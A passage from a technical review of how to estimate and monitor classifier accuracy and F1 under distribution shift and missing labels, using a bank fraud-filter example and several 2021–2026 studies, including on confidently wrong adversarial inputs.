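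*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) found a smaller advantage for thresholded confidence. It tested four image classifiers on small photographs damaged in six ways at five levels of severity. Thresholded confidence missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.049, compared with 0.091 for average confidence. Replacing confidence with a consistency score, which measures how stable a prediction is under mild changes such as a slight rotation or blur, raised the error to 0.124.

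An average error of 0.049 is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but too large for a bank to tell reliably whether accuracy has slipped from 0.96 to 0.93. The error from using average confidence can also be much larger than 0.091. On noisy images from a public set of damaged photographs, the average confidence of 14 other classifiers was 0.38 higher than their accuracy.

In one test of 13 models, stored accuracy scores from clean photographs were a good guide to which model to use on damaged ones, though not to how far its accuracy had fallen. The models ranked almost the same by accuracy on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

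### Reweighting for covariate shift

If the bank assumes covariate shift, it can correct the calibration for the new mix of payments. The correction requires the weights P_new(x)/P_old(x), which are hard to calculate directly when payments have many features. Moreo describes the common solution of training a second classifier to tell new payments from old ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, a payment with a 75% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

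Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE) combines these weights with confidence. It recalibrates the classifier's probabilities on the weighted old data, so that they are right on average for the new mix. It then adds up the recalibrated probabilities for the new inputs to get an expected confusion matrix, which can be used to calculate accuracy, F1 or any similar metric. In the example with two kinds of payment, if 80% of new payments are of the harder kind, reweighting changes a confidence of 0.9 to the correct value, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84.

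Reweighting can't estimate performance on payments unlike any the bank has seen before, because there are no labels from similar payments to reweight. If only a few old payments resemble the new ones, they get very large weights and the estimate becomes noisy. Reweighting also assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same. The music streaming example from the previous section shows how far off the estimate can be when a software fault rather than a change in customers alters the inputs.

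### Testing for a drop larger than a margin

A company that only wants to know whether accuracy is still acceptable may not need an exact estimate. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. The company chooses the largest drop in accuracy it would accept, called the margin, and the test returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

The method starts with several signals related to errors, such as the classifier's top probability and how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the classes. A logistic regression, trained on labelled data set aside for this purpose, combines the signals into a probability that each answer is correct. Averaging these probabilities over the test set and over the new data gives an estimated accuracy for each.

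This test starts from the assumption that accuracy has dropped by more than the margin, whereas most alarms start from the assumption that all is well. It returns "suitable" only if the data make such a drop unlikely, so a shortage of data can't make a classifier look safe. Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the estimated accuracy has gone from 0.96 to 0.95. The estimated drop is 0.01, which is 0.02 less than the margin. If the standard error is 0.005, this difference is four standard errors and the result is "suitable". If the batch is small and the standard error is 0.015, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. A 5% significance level requires about 1.64, so the result is "inconclusive".

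Pouget and colleagues tested the method in about 29,000 experiments on shifts between times, places and subgroups. On a land-use dataset, the method detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. But the standard error covers only chance variation between samples. If the correctness probabilities are too high on the new data, a larger batch shrinks the standard error without correcting the overestimate, so a wrong result looks more certain. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on the new data can't be guaranteed without assumptions, and they recommend regular checks and an adjusted margin.

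The test also concerns accuracy, and a small drop in accuracy can mean a large drop in F1. With 10,000 payments, a 0.03 drop in accuracy is 300 extra errors. If all of them are missed frauds, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.59.

### Why F1 is harder to estimate

To estimate F1 without labels, one can use the formula F1 = 2TP/(R + G) from earlier. The number of flags, G, is known. Adding up the fraud probabilities of the flagged payments gives an estimate of TP. Adding up those of all payments gives an estimate of R, the number of frauds.

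When fraud is rare, R is very sensitive to small errors in probability. Among the 9,000 payments that the fraud filter passes, 2.2% are fraudulent. If the probabilities for those payments average only 1.2%, the estimated number of missed frauds is 110 instead of 200. This makes the accuracy estimate too high by 0.009 and the F1 estimate too high by 0.038.

Class imbalance also makes the probabilities less reliable. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Most calibration methods leave both errors in place because they adjust every confidence by the same rule until the average confidence matches overall accuracy.

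Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate adjustment for each class the classifier predicts and averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimation methods. They tested it on classifiers for everyday photographs and skin lesions under 197 shifts, including images from other hospitals. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Estimated metric | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
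|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| AUC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| Recall | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |

MOVAL improves every estimate, but its average error for F1 is still almost five times its error for accuracy. If the estimated F1 is 0.80, the true F1 could easily be 0.65. The error may be smaller in a task with two fairly common classes, because Li and colleagues calculated F1 separately for every class, including very rare ones, and one of the datasets had 100 classes. Most of the improvement probably comes from the separate adjustments, which alone cut the average F1 error of existing methods from 21.25 to 13.95 points.

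The results were better for outlining organs and lesions in medical scans, where the classifier labels each pixel. The error in estimated F1 fell from 7.05 to 3.44 points for 2D images and from 16.13 to 7.74 points for 3D images. But the researchers used different combinations of methods for different tasks and metrics, and a hospital would have to choose a combination before knowing which works best on its own scans.

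MOVAL is mainly for changes in image acquisition, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues advise users to make sure that the patient population and the meaning of the labels stay the same. They consider the tool fairly robust to changes in prevalence, but estimation was still difficult in an extreme case where the test images came only from the two rarest classes. Separate adjustments reduced the average error in that case from 27.0 to 21.7 points. For severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimate against a small labelled sample.

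### Inputs that make the classifier confidently wrong

All these methods treat low confidence as a sign of error, so an adversary can fool them with inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In the earlier example, thieves add 100 frauds to the bank's 10,000 payments, and the filter might pass each fraud with a confidence of 0.99.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.960 | 0.950 |
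| Average confidence | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| True F1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| F1 estimated from probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Average confidence rises very slightly. The estimated number of missed frauds goes up by one instead of 100, because each hostile payment has an estimated fraud probability of 0.01. Thresholded confidence also fails, because all the hostile payments are above the cutoff. The Suitability Filter fails too if its signals all come from the classifier's output. Reweighting doesn't help because the hostile payments look like old honest ones, and the method works only if such payments are still honest.

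Attacks can reliably produce this kind of confidence. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 image classifiers by changing each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255. A random attacked image got lower confidence than a random clean one only 37% of the time, and only 2% of the time with changes of up to 8 levels. They didn't run the accuracy estimators on these images, but an estimator that relies on confidence would probably have given a higher accuracy estimate for the attacked images than for the clean ones.

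The consistency score was worse than confidence for estimating accuracy on damaged photographs, but much better at detecting these attacks. In 83% of comparisons between a clean and an attacked image, the clean image's prediction was more stable. Kalita and Singh then designed an attack that also tried to keep the wrong prediction stable, allowing changes of up to 4 levels. With moderate emphasis on stability, 70% of attacks succeeded and the score ranked images correctly in 67% of comparisons. With strong emphasis, the score ranked images correctly in only 9% of comparisons, but only 6% of attacks succeeded. At least with this attack design, the attacker had to give up some success to avoid detection.

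### When labels arrive only for approved cases

A company usually has some labels, but often not for a random sample of cases. A lender gets them only for the applicants it accepts, and a bank that blocks every flagged payment gets them only for the payments it lets through. If the lender's model starts rejecting good applicants, its loan data won't include any of these errors.

If the bank investigates a random 10% of blocked payments and eventually gets labels for all the payments it didn't block, metrics calculated directly from those labels will be very misleading.

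| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 800 | 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Payments with labels | 80 | 200 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The second row includes all the missed frauds but only a tenth of the caught ones. Precision is still right because the investigated payments are a random sample of the flagged ones. The bank can correct the other metrics by counting each investigated payment ten times (inverse-propensity weighting). A lender can do the same only if it approves a random share of the applicants its model would reject and accepts the losses.

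This weighting requires the correct probability that each case is investigated. Prati and de Faria simulated a lender that investigated 30% of flagged cases that were truly positive but only 5% of flagged cases that were negative. Weighting by the model's decision alone overestimated recall by 0.23. The weighted estimate can also be very noisy with a short memory, because one investigated fraud represents many others.

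### Stand-ins for missing labels

Prati and de Faria propose filling in missing labels with calibrated probabilities. If a flagged payment has a calibrated fraud probability of 0.7, it counts as 0.7 true positives and 0.3 false positives. When the real label arrives, the program removes exactly those fractions and enters the label instead. Payments that never get a label keep their stand-ins. The confusion matrix is therefore part measurement and part estimate, and the error comes from the stand-ins:

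true matrix − estimated matrix = sum over unlabelled cases of weight × (label − stand-in) × prediction.

If the stand-ins are right on average for each kind of prediction, the estimate's expected error is zero. The calibration uses only labels that have arrived, so it lags behind any change. For flagged payments, the calibration depends entirely on the few the bank investigates.

F1 estimates made without labels depend heavily on calibration. In a test on 284,807 card transactions, the true F1 was 0.012. Using the classifier's raw probabilities in place of the missing labels gave an estimate of 0.947, while using calibrated probabilities gave 0.011. The raw estimate was too high because the classifier had flagged every unlabeled payment, so its own probabilities supported its decisions.

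The main experiments used those card transactions and 148,517 records of network traffic, where the positives were attacks. The data and labels were real, but Prati and de Faria simulated which labels would be missing or late. They assumed the user gets labels for all unflagged cases and 10% of flagged ones. The table gives the average error of each estimate, and a negative number means the estimate was too low.

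| Data | Metric | Using only available labels | Using stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | Recall | −0.426 | −0.010 |
| Card fraud, labels about 300 transactions late | Recall | −0.416 | −0.140 |
| Card fraud, labels about 300 transactions late | F1 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Recall | −0.235 | −0.004 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Precision | −0.001 | −0.089 |
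| Network attacks, no delay | F1 | −0.133 | −0.049 |

Stand-ins almost completely corrected the recall estimates for network attacks, and for card fraud when labels weren't delayed. For network attacks, they only partly corrected the F1 estimate, and they made the precision estimate worse because it was already accurate. For card fraud with late labels, an F1 error of −0.010 is large because the true F1 was only about 0.014. That classifier raised too many false alarms to be useful in practice, so the network data are probably more informative about a working system.

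The precision error on network attacks arises because the values standing in for missing labels were too low. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined, these values averaged 0.862 for unlabelled flagged records, but 96.0% of those records were attacks. Nine-tenths of all flagged records were unlabelled, so the gap would lower the precision estimate by 0.9 × 0.098 = 0.088, almost exactly the average error in the table.

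Inverse-propensity weighting did better, with an average recall error of at most 0.005 on both datasets when it used the whole history. Prati and de Faria note that they knew the exact probability of getting a label only because they simulated the process. A bank that picks its own random sample to investigate would also know this probability, so weighting seems the better choice there if the bank has enough data.

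Late labels alone cause less trouble than missing ones if they arrive quickly relative to the period the score covers. In simulations where labels arrived about 25 cases late and the score covered about the last 100 cases, recall estimated from the available labels was off by 0.007. In another simulation, positives took much longer to confirm than negatives. Uncorrected recall was still nearly right, but using stand-ins for the missing labels made it 0.055 too high.

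If labels take 120 days to arrive and the bank calculates F1 over the last 30 days, every payment leaves the window before its label arrives. The F1 on the dashboard is then calculated entirely from the model's own calibrated estimates, so it has all the weaknesses of the label-free methods.

### An alarm on recall and specificity

Once labels arrive, F1 is a poor basis for an alarm because it changes with prevalence. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 5% lowered F1 by 0.49 although the classifier hadn't changed. The fall also made an F1 alarm less sensitive, so when the classifier later got worse, the alarm went off in only 3% to 19% of runs.

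They propose an alarm on recall and specificity instead, which label shift doesn't change. The program updates recall only when a labelled positive arrives and specificity only when a labelled negative arrives. Otherwise, the running average of recall would give too much weight to older periods in which positives were more common. With current recall r and specificity s, and reference values r₀ and s₀, the alarm uses

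(r − r₀)²/Var(r − r₀) + (s − s₀)²/Var(s − s₀),

where each variance is the amount of chance variation to expect. The alarm goes off if the sum is too large. Because the program checks it after every case, a threshold from a standard statistical table would lead to a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs. Prati and de Faria therefore set the threshold by simulation to get a rate of 5%.

In simulations, label shift didn't raise the new alarm's false-alarm rate. A widely used detector that tracks the overall error rate had a false-alarm rate up to 70 percentage points higher under label shift when the classifier's error rate differed between the classes. The new alarm detected a 0.2 drop in specificity in 86% of runs, but an equal drop in recall in only 53%. Recall is harder to monitor because only positives count towards it. The alarm detected the drop in recall 19% of the time with about 25 positives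 after the change, and 85% of the time with about 250.

Tests with real data show a more serious limit. When Prati and de Faria drew cases at random from real datasets and changed only the prevalence, the alarm again raised no extra false alarms. But when they kept electricity-market and airline records in their original order, it went off in 68% to 99% of runs, although they had introduced no change. This is partly because neighbouring records resemble each other, so recall and specificity vary more than the formula allows for. The rest seems to be real change over time in what each class looks like, so some of these alarms may not be false. Raising the threshold enough to stop them also left the alarm almost unable to detect the damage that the researchers had added on purpose.

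## Which evaluation frameworks are built to react to shift?

Before releasing a filter, a bank doesn't know how payments will change. But it can alter its labelled test set, by making some kinds of payment more common or by editing individual payments, and measure how much worse the filter does. Several evaluation frameworks turn the result into a score. Unlike F1 on a fixed test set, this score depends on how the classifier responds to change, but only to the kinds of change the tester tries.

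### The worst share of the data

Suppose the test set contains five equally large groups of payments, and the fraud filter has error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10% in them. Its overall error rate is 4%. In the worst 40% of the data, the last two groups, the error rate is 7%. For the worst 30%, the bank takes the last group and half of the one before, which gives an error rate of 8%.

The worst-case figure also gives an upper limit on the error rate after a shift. If no group becomes more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common, and the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall error rate can't exceed 7%. Most shifts do less harm than that. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect depends on how much the groups' shares change, how much their error rates differ, and whether the high-error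 groups grow or shrink. If the last group grows from 20% to 30% of payments and the first shrinks by the same amount, the filter's error rate rises to 4.9%. If the first group grows by that amount and the last shrinks instead, the error rate falls to 3.1%.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method in which the tester chooses which variables can shift (mutable) and which keep their original distribution (immutable). Suppose the first three groups are payments by regular customers and the last two are payments by students. If the bank expects the customer mix to stay the same, the worst 40% must include 40% of the payments from each kind of customer. Out of 10,000 payments, that means 2,400 by regular customers, with 68 errors, and 1,600 by students, with 160 errors. The worst-case error rate is then 5.7% instead of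 7%.

In general, for a share s of the data,

worst-case loss = (1/s) × average of h × μ,

where μ is the expected loss for a record with given values of the mutable and immutable variables. h is 1 for records in the worst share and 0 for the rest, and it must average s at every value of the immutable variables.

Real data rarely fall into five groups, so the method trains a second model to predict the loss from the chosen variables. It applies this model to labelled records held out from its training, selects those with the highest predicted losses and averages their actual losses. A small correction accounts for selecting slightly more or less than the intended share. The method works only with losses that can be averaged over individual records, such as an error or a cost, so it doesn't apply directly to F1.

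Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They wanted to know what would happen if doctors ordered a lab test more often, so they took data from 10,000 patients at Hospital A, held demographics and disease status fixed, and let test orders vary. Doctors there ordered the test for 11% of patients. In the worst 39% of the data, the rate was 23%, the same as at Hospital B. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, and its accuracy at Hospital B was close to the estimate for the worst 39%.

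This is a rare check against a real shift, but it covers only one pair of hospitals in the same network. The researchers also needed Hospital B's testing rate to know which share to look at. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so accuracy barely reflects missed cases. Applying the method only to patients with sepsis would give a worst-case recall, but a sample of 10,000 includes only about 210 such patients.

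The method can also identify the conditions in which a model does badly. In the worst shares of the sepsis data, test orders had less to do with whether the patient was ill. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Like other reweighting, the method can't cover situations missing from the data, such as intensive care when all the records come from an emergency department. Estimates for small shares need a large dataset, because they depend on few records and the second model may smooth over small pockets of high error.

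### The smallest shift that does damage

To use a worst-case loss, the bank has to decide how large a shift to prepare for, and it may not know. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) instead have the tester set the highest acceptable loss, and their method finds the smallest shift that would raise the loss to that level. A manager can set a loss limit more easily than predict how far a distribution might move.

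They measure the size of a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for groups of payments is

sum over groups of new share × log(new share / old share).

This is 0 if nothing changes. Stability is the smallest value that raises the average loss to the limit y. Finding it doesn't require a search through every possible mix, because it equals

the maximum over λ of λy − log(average of e^(λR)),

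where R is the loss in each group. The most damaging mix weights each group in proportion to e^(λR), so high-loss groups grow the most.

The fraud filter reaches a limit of 6% when the five groups make up 11%, 12%, 15%, 17% and 45% of payments. The table compares this filter with another that has the same overall error rate but more even results.

| | Fraud filter | More even filter |
|---|---|---|
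| Error rates in the five groups | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 10% | 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% |
| Overall error rate | 4% | 4% |
| Error rate in the worst 40% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Stability at a limit of 6% | 0.17 | 1.61 |

The more even filter reaches 6% only if every payment comes from its worst group.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on models that predict whether a low-income American visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They trained the models on 2015 survey data and computed stability for shifts in ten variables, such as employment, health status and enrolment in Medicaid (public health insurance). The limit was an error rate of 44%.

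| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

The LightGBM model had the lowest error rate and the lowest stability. On later survey data, up to 2018, its performance fell substantially while the other two models held up. It had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over those years. The stability score was less useful for choosing between the other two models, which did about equally well in later years despite scoring differently.

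With only three models, a random guess would pick out the worst one a third of the time. An error rate of 44% is close to chance for a yes-or-no question, although LightGBM was the least stable at lower limits too. High limits also make the answer harder to estimate, because it depends on rare records with very large losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for one family of long-tailed losses, every estimator needs much more data in this case.

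### Altered records and changed groups together

Reweighting makes some payments count for more but leaves each payment as it was. An adversary or a faulty sensor changes the records themselves. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend the stability measure to cover both. Each record can move to new feature values and take on a new weight, at a cost of

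θ₁ × new weight × squared change in the features + θ₂ × cost of the change in weight.

The label has to stay the same. Stability is the lowest average penalty for changes that raise the loss to the limit. A very large θ₁ rules out altered records and reduces stability to the measure of Namkoong and colleagues, while a very large θ₂ rules out reweighting.

The choice of θ₁ and θ₂ can change which model looks best. Blanchet and colleagues trained small neural networks on income, health insurance and COVID-19 data. Adversarial training, which includes altered records in its training data, gave the most stable networks when the measure emphasised alterations. "Tilted" training, which puts more weight on records with high losses, did best when the measure emphasised changes in group sizes. These results fit the purpose of each method, but the framework itself calculated the shifts, so they don't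 show that the score predicts failures on later data.

The tester can also allow changes to one feature at a time. On the income data, this showed that two models were very sensitive to the feature for whether a person is American Indian. One of them, a neural network, was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training that altered only that feature improved accuracy for the worst group more than adversarial training that altered all the racial features.

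### Accuracy as an attack gets stronger

Security researchers often attack a classifier at several strengths and plot its accuracy against the strength. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, summarise the curve with a Robustness Index, the average accuracy from no attack up to a maximum strength:

Robustness Index = (1/δ_max) × area under the accuracy curve from 0 to δ_max.

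Here δ is the largest change to any one feature, and δ_max was 0.3 standard deviations. A neural network that detects phishing websites had an accuracy of 0.91 without an attack and 0.30 at δ_max. Its index was about 0.62, compared with the midpoint of 0.605 if accuracy had fallen in a straight line. A neural network that detects intrusions in computer traffic had an index of 0.69 under the same attack, although its accuracy without an attack was only about 0.74.

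Different curves can have the same index, just as different confusion matrices can have the same F1. A classifier whose accuracy falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.50 has an index of 0.70, and so does one whose accuracy is always 0.70. A bank that rarely faces attacks would probably prefer the first.

The index also depends on the attack. The attack that lowered accuracy to 0.30 changes every feature in one step, in the direction that most increases the loss. A second attack takes ten smaller steps and should be stronger, but it gave a higher index, about 0.76. In a follow-up study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey traced this to the step size. On the network traffic, increasing the step size from 0.005 to 0.10 lowered the index from 0.776 to 0.674, below the 0.713 for the one-step attack.

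The follow-up also tested XGBoost, a classifier made of decision trees, with two attacks that need only the model's outputs. ZOO makes tiny changes to each feature to find which direction increases the loss. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Index under ZOO | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
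| Network intrusions | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| Traffic from connected devices | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 |

Someone who tested the phishing classifier only with the ZOO attack would have considered it almost immune. ZOO fails because the output of decision trees changes in jumps, so a tiny change to a feature usually has no effect and gives ZOO no direction to follow. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps on the phishing data made no difference. Half the sites in the phishing data are phishing sites, so a program that always gave the same answer would have an index of 0.50, well above XGBoost's 0.362 under the stronger attack.

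Rajhans and Khawarey recommend reporting the index under the strongest available attack, and comparing indexes only if they use the same maximum strength. However, some of the altered traffic records may be impossible in practice, because the number of packets limits the number of bytes.

The original study lists an index of 0.92 for a network with an accuracy of 0.73 without an attack. That can't be right if attacks only lower accuracy, because the average of a falling curve can't be higher than its starting point.

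### Do the answers stay the same?

Carvalho and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong basis for measuring robustness. They want a measure that doesn't rise as the shift gets stronger and that distinguishes between models only by how they respond to the shift. Accuracy fails the second condition. A perfect classifier and one that always gives the same answer are both unaffected by any change in the inputs, but their accuracies differ. Accuracy also leaves out the classifier's confidence.

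Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares a model's class probabilities for each input with those for an altered copy. For N inputs and K classes, it is the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

(1/N) × sum over inputs of log(K × sum over classes of p × p′),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of a class for the original and the copy. The number β makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter. Sharper probabilities raise the score when the two answers match and lower it when they don't. The result ranges from 0 to log K.

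A simple case shows how the score works. Suppose a filter with two classes is equally confident about every payment, and a share a of its answers stay the same after the alteration. If a is at least one half, the best β gives

a log(2a) + (1 − a) log(2(1 − a)).

The score is 0.69 if every answer stays the same, 0.37 if 90% do and 0 if half do. The bank can calculate it without the true labels, but it needs an altered copy of each input. It can make such copies of stored payments, whereas next month's payments have no originals to compare them with.

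In tests on small photographs, posterior agreement gave a low score to a model with no defence against attacks, while the share of failed attacks made that model look more robust. The model stayed confident when the attack changed its answer. On a larger set of photographs with stronger attacks, both measures ranked the models in the same order. Carvalho and colleagues also used posterior agreement to choose which version of a model to keep during training on coloured digits. Compared with choosing by validation accuracy, this raised test accuracy by up to 16.6 percentage points and lowered it by at most 2.8.

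The argument about the constant classifier is correct but limited, and it also shows why agreement isn't enough to decide whether to release a filter. A fraud filter that never flags anything gets the highest possible score of 0.69 while catching no fraud. The example is also a weaker objection to a simpler measure, the fall in accuracy between the originals and the copies, because that fall is zero for both the constant and the perfect classifier. Agreement does detect changes that cancel out in accuracy. If an alteration makes 200 correct answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right among 10,000 payments, accuracy stays the same, but agreement in the simple case above falls from 0.69 to 0.53.

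Posterior agreement does not always have the properties its designers want. In the digit experiments, they changed up to five features of each image, such as its colour, position and size. When they changed all five, accuracy fell but agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. A rise breaks the first requirement if more changed features count as a stronger shift. The designers recommend using both kinds of measure.

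*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting paths of movement, uses such a combination. It measures quality by comparing each model with a simple baseline, and stability by comparing the model's results with and without a shift. It includes quality since a weak predictor may get little worse "simply because it had little to lose". *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) likewise treats stability as an addition to accuracy. In its experiments, two models that estimated temperature from different sensors looked the same on standard tests but disagreed systematically when conditions changed over time.

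### One score for each source

A benchmark can also collect data from several real sources and report results for each one. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) does this for detectors of AI-generated music. It has 828 tracks from 15 groups of sources, with 579 reserved for the final test. Recordings that come from the same original stay in the same split, so a version of a test track can't appear in the data used to set the threshold. That threshold is the one with the highest recall among those that wrongly flag at most 5% of human-made tracks in a separate calibration set.

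The table gives results for the two best detectors. AIME is a collection of tracks from several music generators, and Suno and Udio are commercial generators. The last two rows are for human-made music.

| | ArtifactNet | Deezer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, all sources | 0.923 | 0.758 |
| Recall, AIME | 0.926 | 0.332 |
| Recall, Suno | 0.897 | 0.968 |
| Recall, Udio | 0.650 | 0.875 |
| False positive rate, Free Music Archive | 0.040 | 0.020 |
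| False positive rate, web music | 0.000 | 0.211 |

ArtifactNet has a much higher F1 than Deezer, but the gap depends on the mix of sources. Suppose a website received AI music only from Udio and human-made music only from the Free Music Archive, with the same ratio of AI to human-made tracks as the test. At the rates in the table, ArtifactNet's F1 would be 0.78 and Deezer's 0.93. If the human-made tracks came from the web sources instead, Deezer would wrongly flag about a fifth of them. Users can make this calculation for their own mix from the rates for each source, but not from the overall F1.

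AI tracks also make up about three quarters of the test, so flagging every track would give an F1 of 0.86, higher than Deezer's. A third detector, CLAM, comes close to flagging everything at its usual threshold. It flags 89% of the AI tracks and 94% of the human-made ones, which works out to an F1 of about 0.81.

ArtifactNet also produced no result for 17 of the 579 test tracks, all of them human-made, judging by the published rates. Counting the failures as errors lowers its F1 only from 0.923 to 0.904, but raises its false positive rate from 2.9% to 13.5%. Oh therefore reports failures separately instead of leaving those tracks out. The benchmark is small, and ArtifactNet is Oh's own detector, so the ranking is less convincing than the differences between sources.

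### Assumptions, labels and real shifts

| Framework | What it assumes about the shift | Labels needed | Check against real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case subpopulation | Chosen variables change; the rest of the data behaves as before | Labelled test set | One other hospital, with a good match |
| Stability | Groups change in size; the 2024 version also allows altered records | Labelled test set | Later survey years, with a partly correct ranking |
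| Robustness Index | The attacker uses the tested attack, up to the tested strength | Labelled test set | Calculated attacks only |
| Posterior agreement | The tester can reproduce the alteration on stored inputs | None, but needs an altered copy of each input | Artificial changes only |
| Results by source | New inputs resemble a mix of the known sources | Label and source of each item | Real sources, but no later data from them |

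For the 2024 version of stability, the comparisons of training methods used only calculated shifts.

A bank that expects more students among its customers can learn a lot from reweighting its old payments, because it already has labelled payments from students. Altering old payments might work better for a new kind of fraud that isn't in the test set, if that fraud resembles a small change to an old payment.

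There are too few real checks to show which framework best predicts failures. A bank with several years of labelled payments could run its own test, much as Namkoong and colleagues did with the health survey. It would train several filters on an early year, score them using only that year's data, then check whether the filters with the best scores held up best in later years.

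## Which error measures should be reported beside F1?

The best measure to report beside F1 depends on how people use the classifier's output.

| Use of the output | Error to report | Unit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a total | False alarms minus misses | Items | Labels for a random sample of current inputs |
| Research | Estimated coefficient minus the one from true labels | Same as the coefficient | Human labels for a random sample |
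| Decisions | Expected cost | Money, or number of false alarms | Labels, and a cost for each kind of error |
| Steering a vehicle | Distance from the intended path | Metres | A simulator or test track |

The count error should keep its sign. If a filter counts 200 frauds too many one month and 200 too few the next, the reported total falls by 400 even if actual fraud is unchanged, yet the unsigned error is 200 in both months. A bank that uses the filter both to block payments and to publish a fraud total needs to report the cost of misclassified payments as well as the count error.

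### Expected cost

Expected cost weights each kind of error by the harm it does:

expected cost = cost of a miss × FN + cost of a false alarm × FP.

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank as much as ten false alarms. The three filters from earlier would then have very different costs, measured in false alarms, even though they all have an F1 of 0.80.

| Filter | Missed frauds | False alarms | Expected cost |
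|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Cautious | 300 | 50 | 3,050 |
| Aggressive | 100 | 350 | 1,350 |

The three would cost the same only if a missed fraud cost 1.5 times as much as a false alarm, which is the ratio F1 implies at a score of 0.80.

Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared three models that screen survey respondents for a history of prescription opioid misuse. The test set had 1,937 people, including 226 who had misused opioids. Two of the models use the same set of decision trees with different thresholds, and the third, RUSBoost, is another tree-based method. F1 can be calculated from the published counts.

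| Model | Missed | False alarms | F1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms | 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, usual threshold | 139 | 119 | 0.40 | 258 | 536 | 1,509 |
| Trees, lower threshold | 110 | 207 | 0.42 | 317 | 537 | 1,307 |
| RUSBoost | 118 | 170 | 0.43 | 288 | 524 | 1,350 |

Each model has the lowest total cost at one of these cost ratios. Two models have the same total cost when the cost ratio equals the difference in their false alarms divided by the difference in their misses. RUSBoost has a lower total cost than the trees with the usual threshold above a ratio of 51/21, or about 2.4. The trees with the lower threshold have a lower total cost than RUSBoost only above 37/8, or about 4.6. Washton and Toma conclude that the trees with the lower threshold have the lowest total cost above a ratio of about 3, but that is the ratio at which they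 overtake the trees with the usual threshold.

RUSBoost has the highest F1. At an F1 of 0.43, one miss counts as much as about 3.7 false alarms, so RUSBoost is the right choice for a clinic that weighs the two errors in about that ratio. The choice between RUSBoost and the lower threshold is uncertain in any case, because they differ by only eight missed people and the 95% intervals for their recall overlap (0.41–0.54 and 0.45–0.58).

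### Net benefit

An expected cost of 2,200 doesn't tell the bank whether the filter is worth using. Net benefit, a measure common in medical research, makes it easy to compare a classifier with two simple policies, acting on every case and acting on none. For n cases,

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t),

where t is the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer. That doctor's t is 10%, and t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For the bank, t/(1 − t) is 1/10 and t is about 9%.

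The original filter has a net benefit of 0.08 − 0.02/10 = 0.078. This is as good as catching 7.8 frauds per 100 payments with no false alarms. Flagging every payment gives 0.10 − 0.90/10 = 0.01, and flagging none gives 0. The cautious filter has a net benefit of 0.070 and the aggressive one 0.087, so net benefit ranks the filters in the same order as expected cost does.

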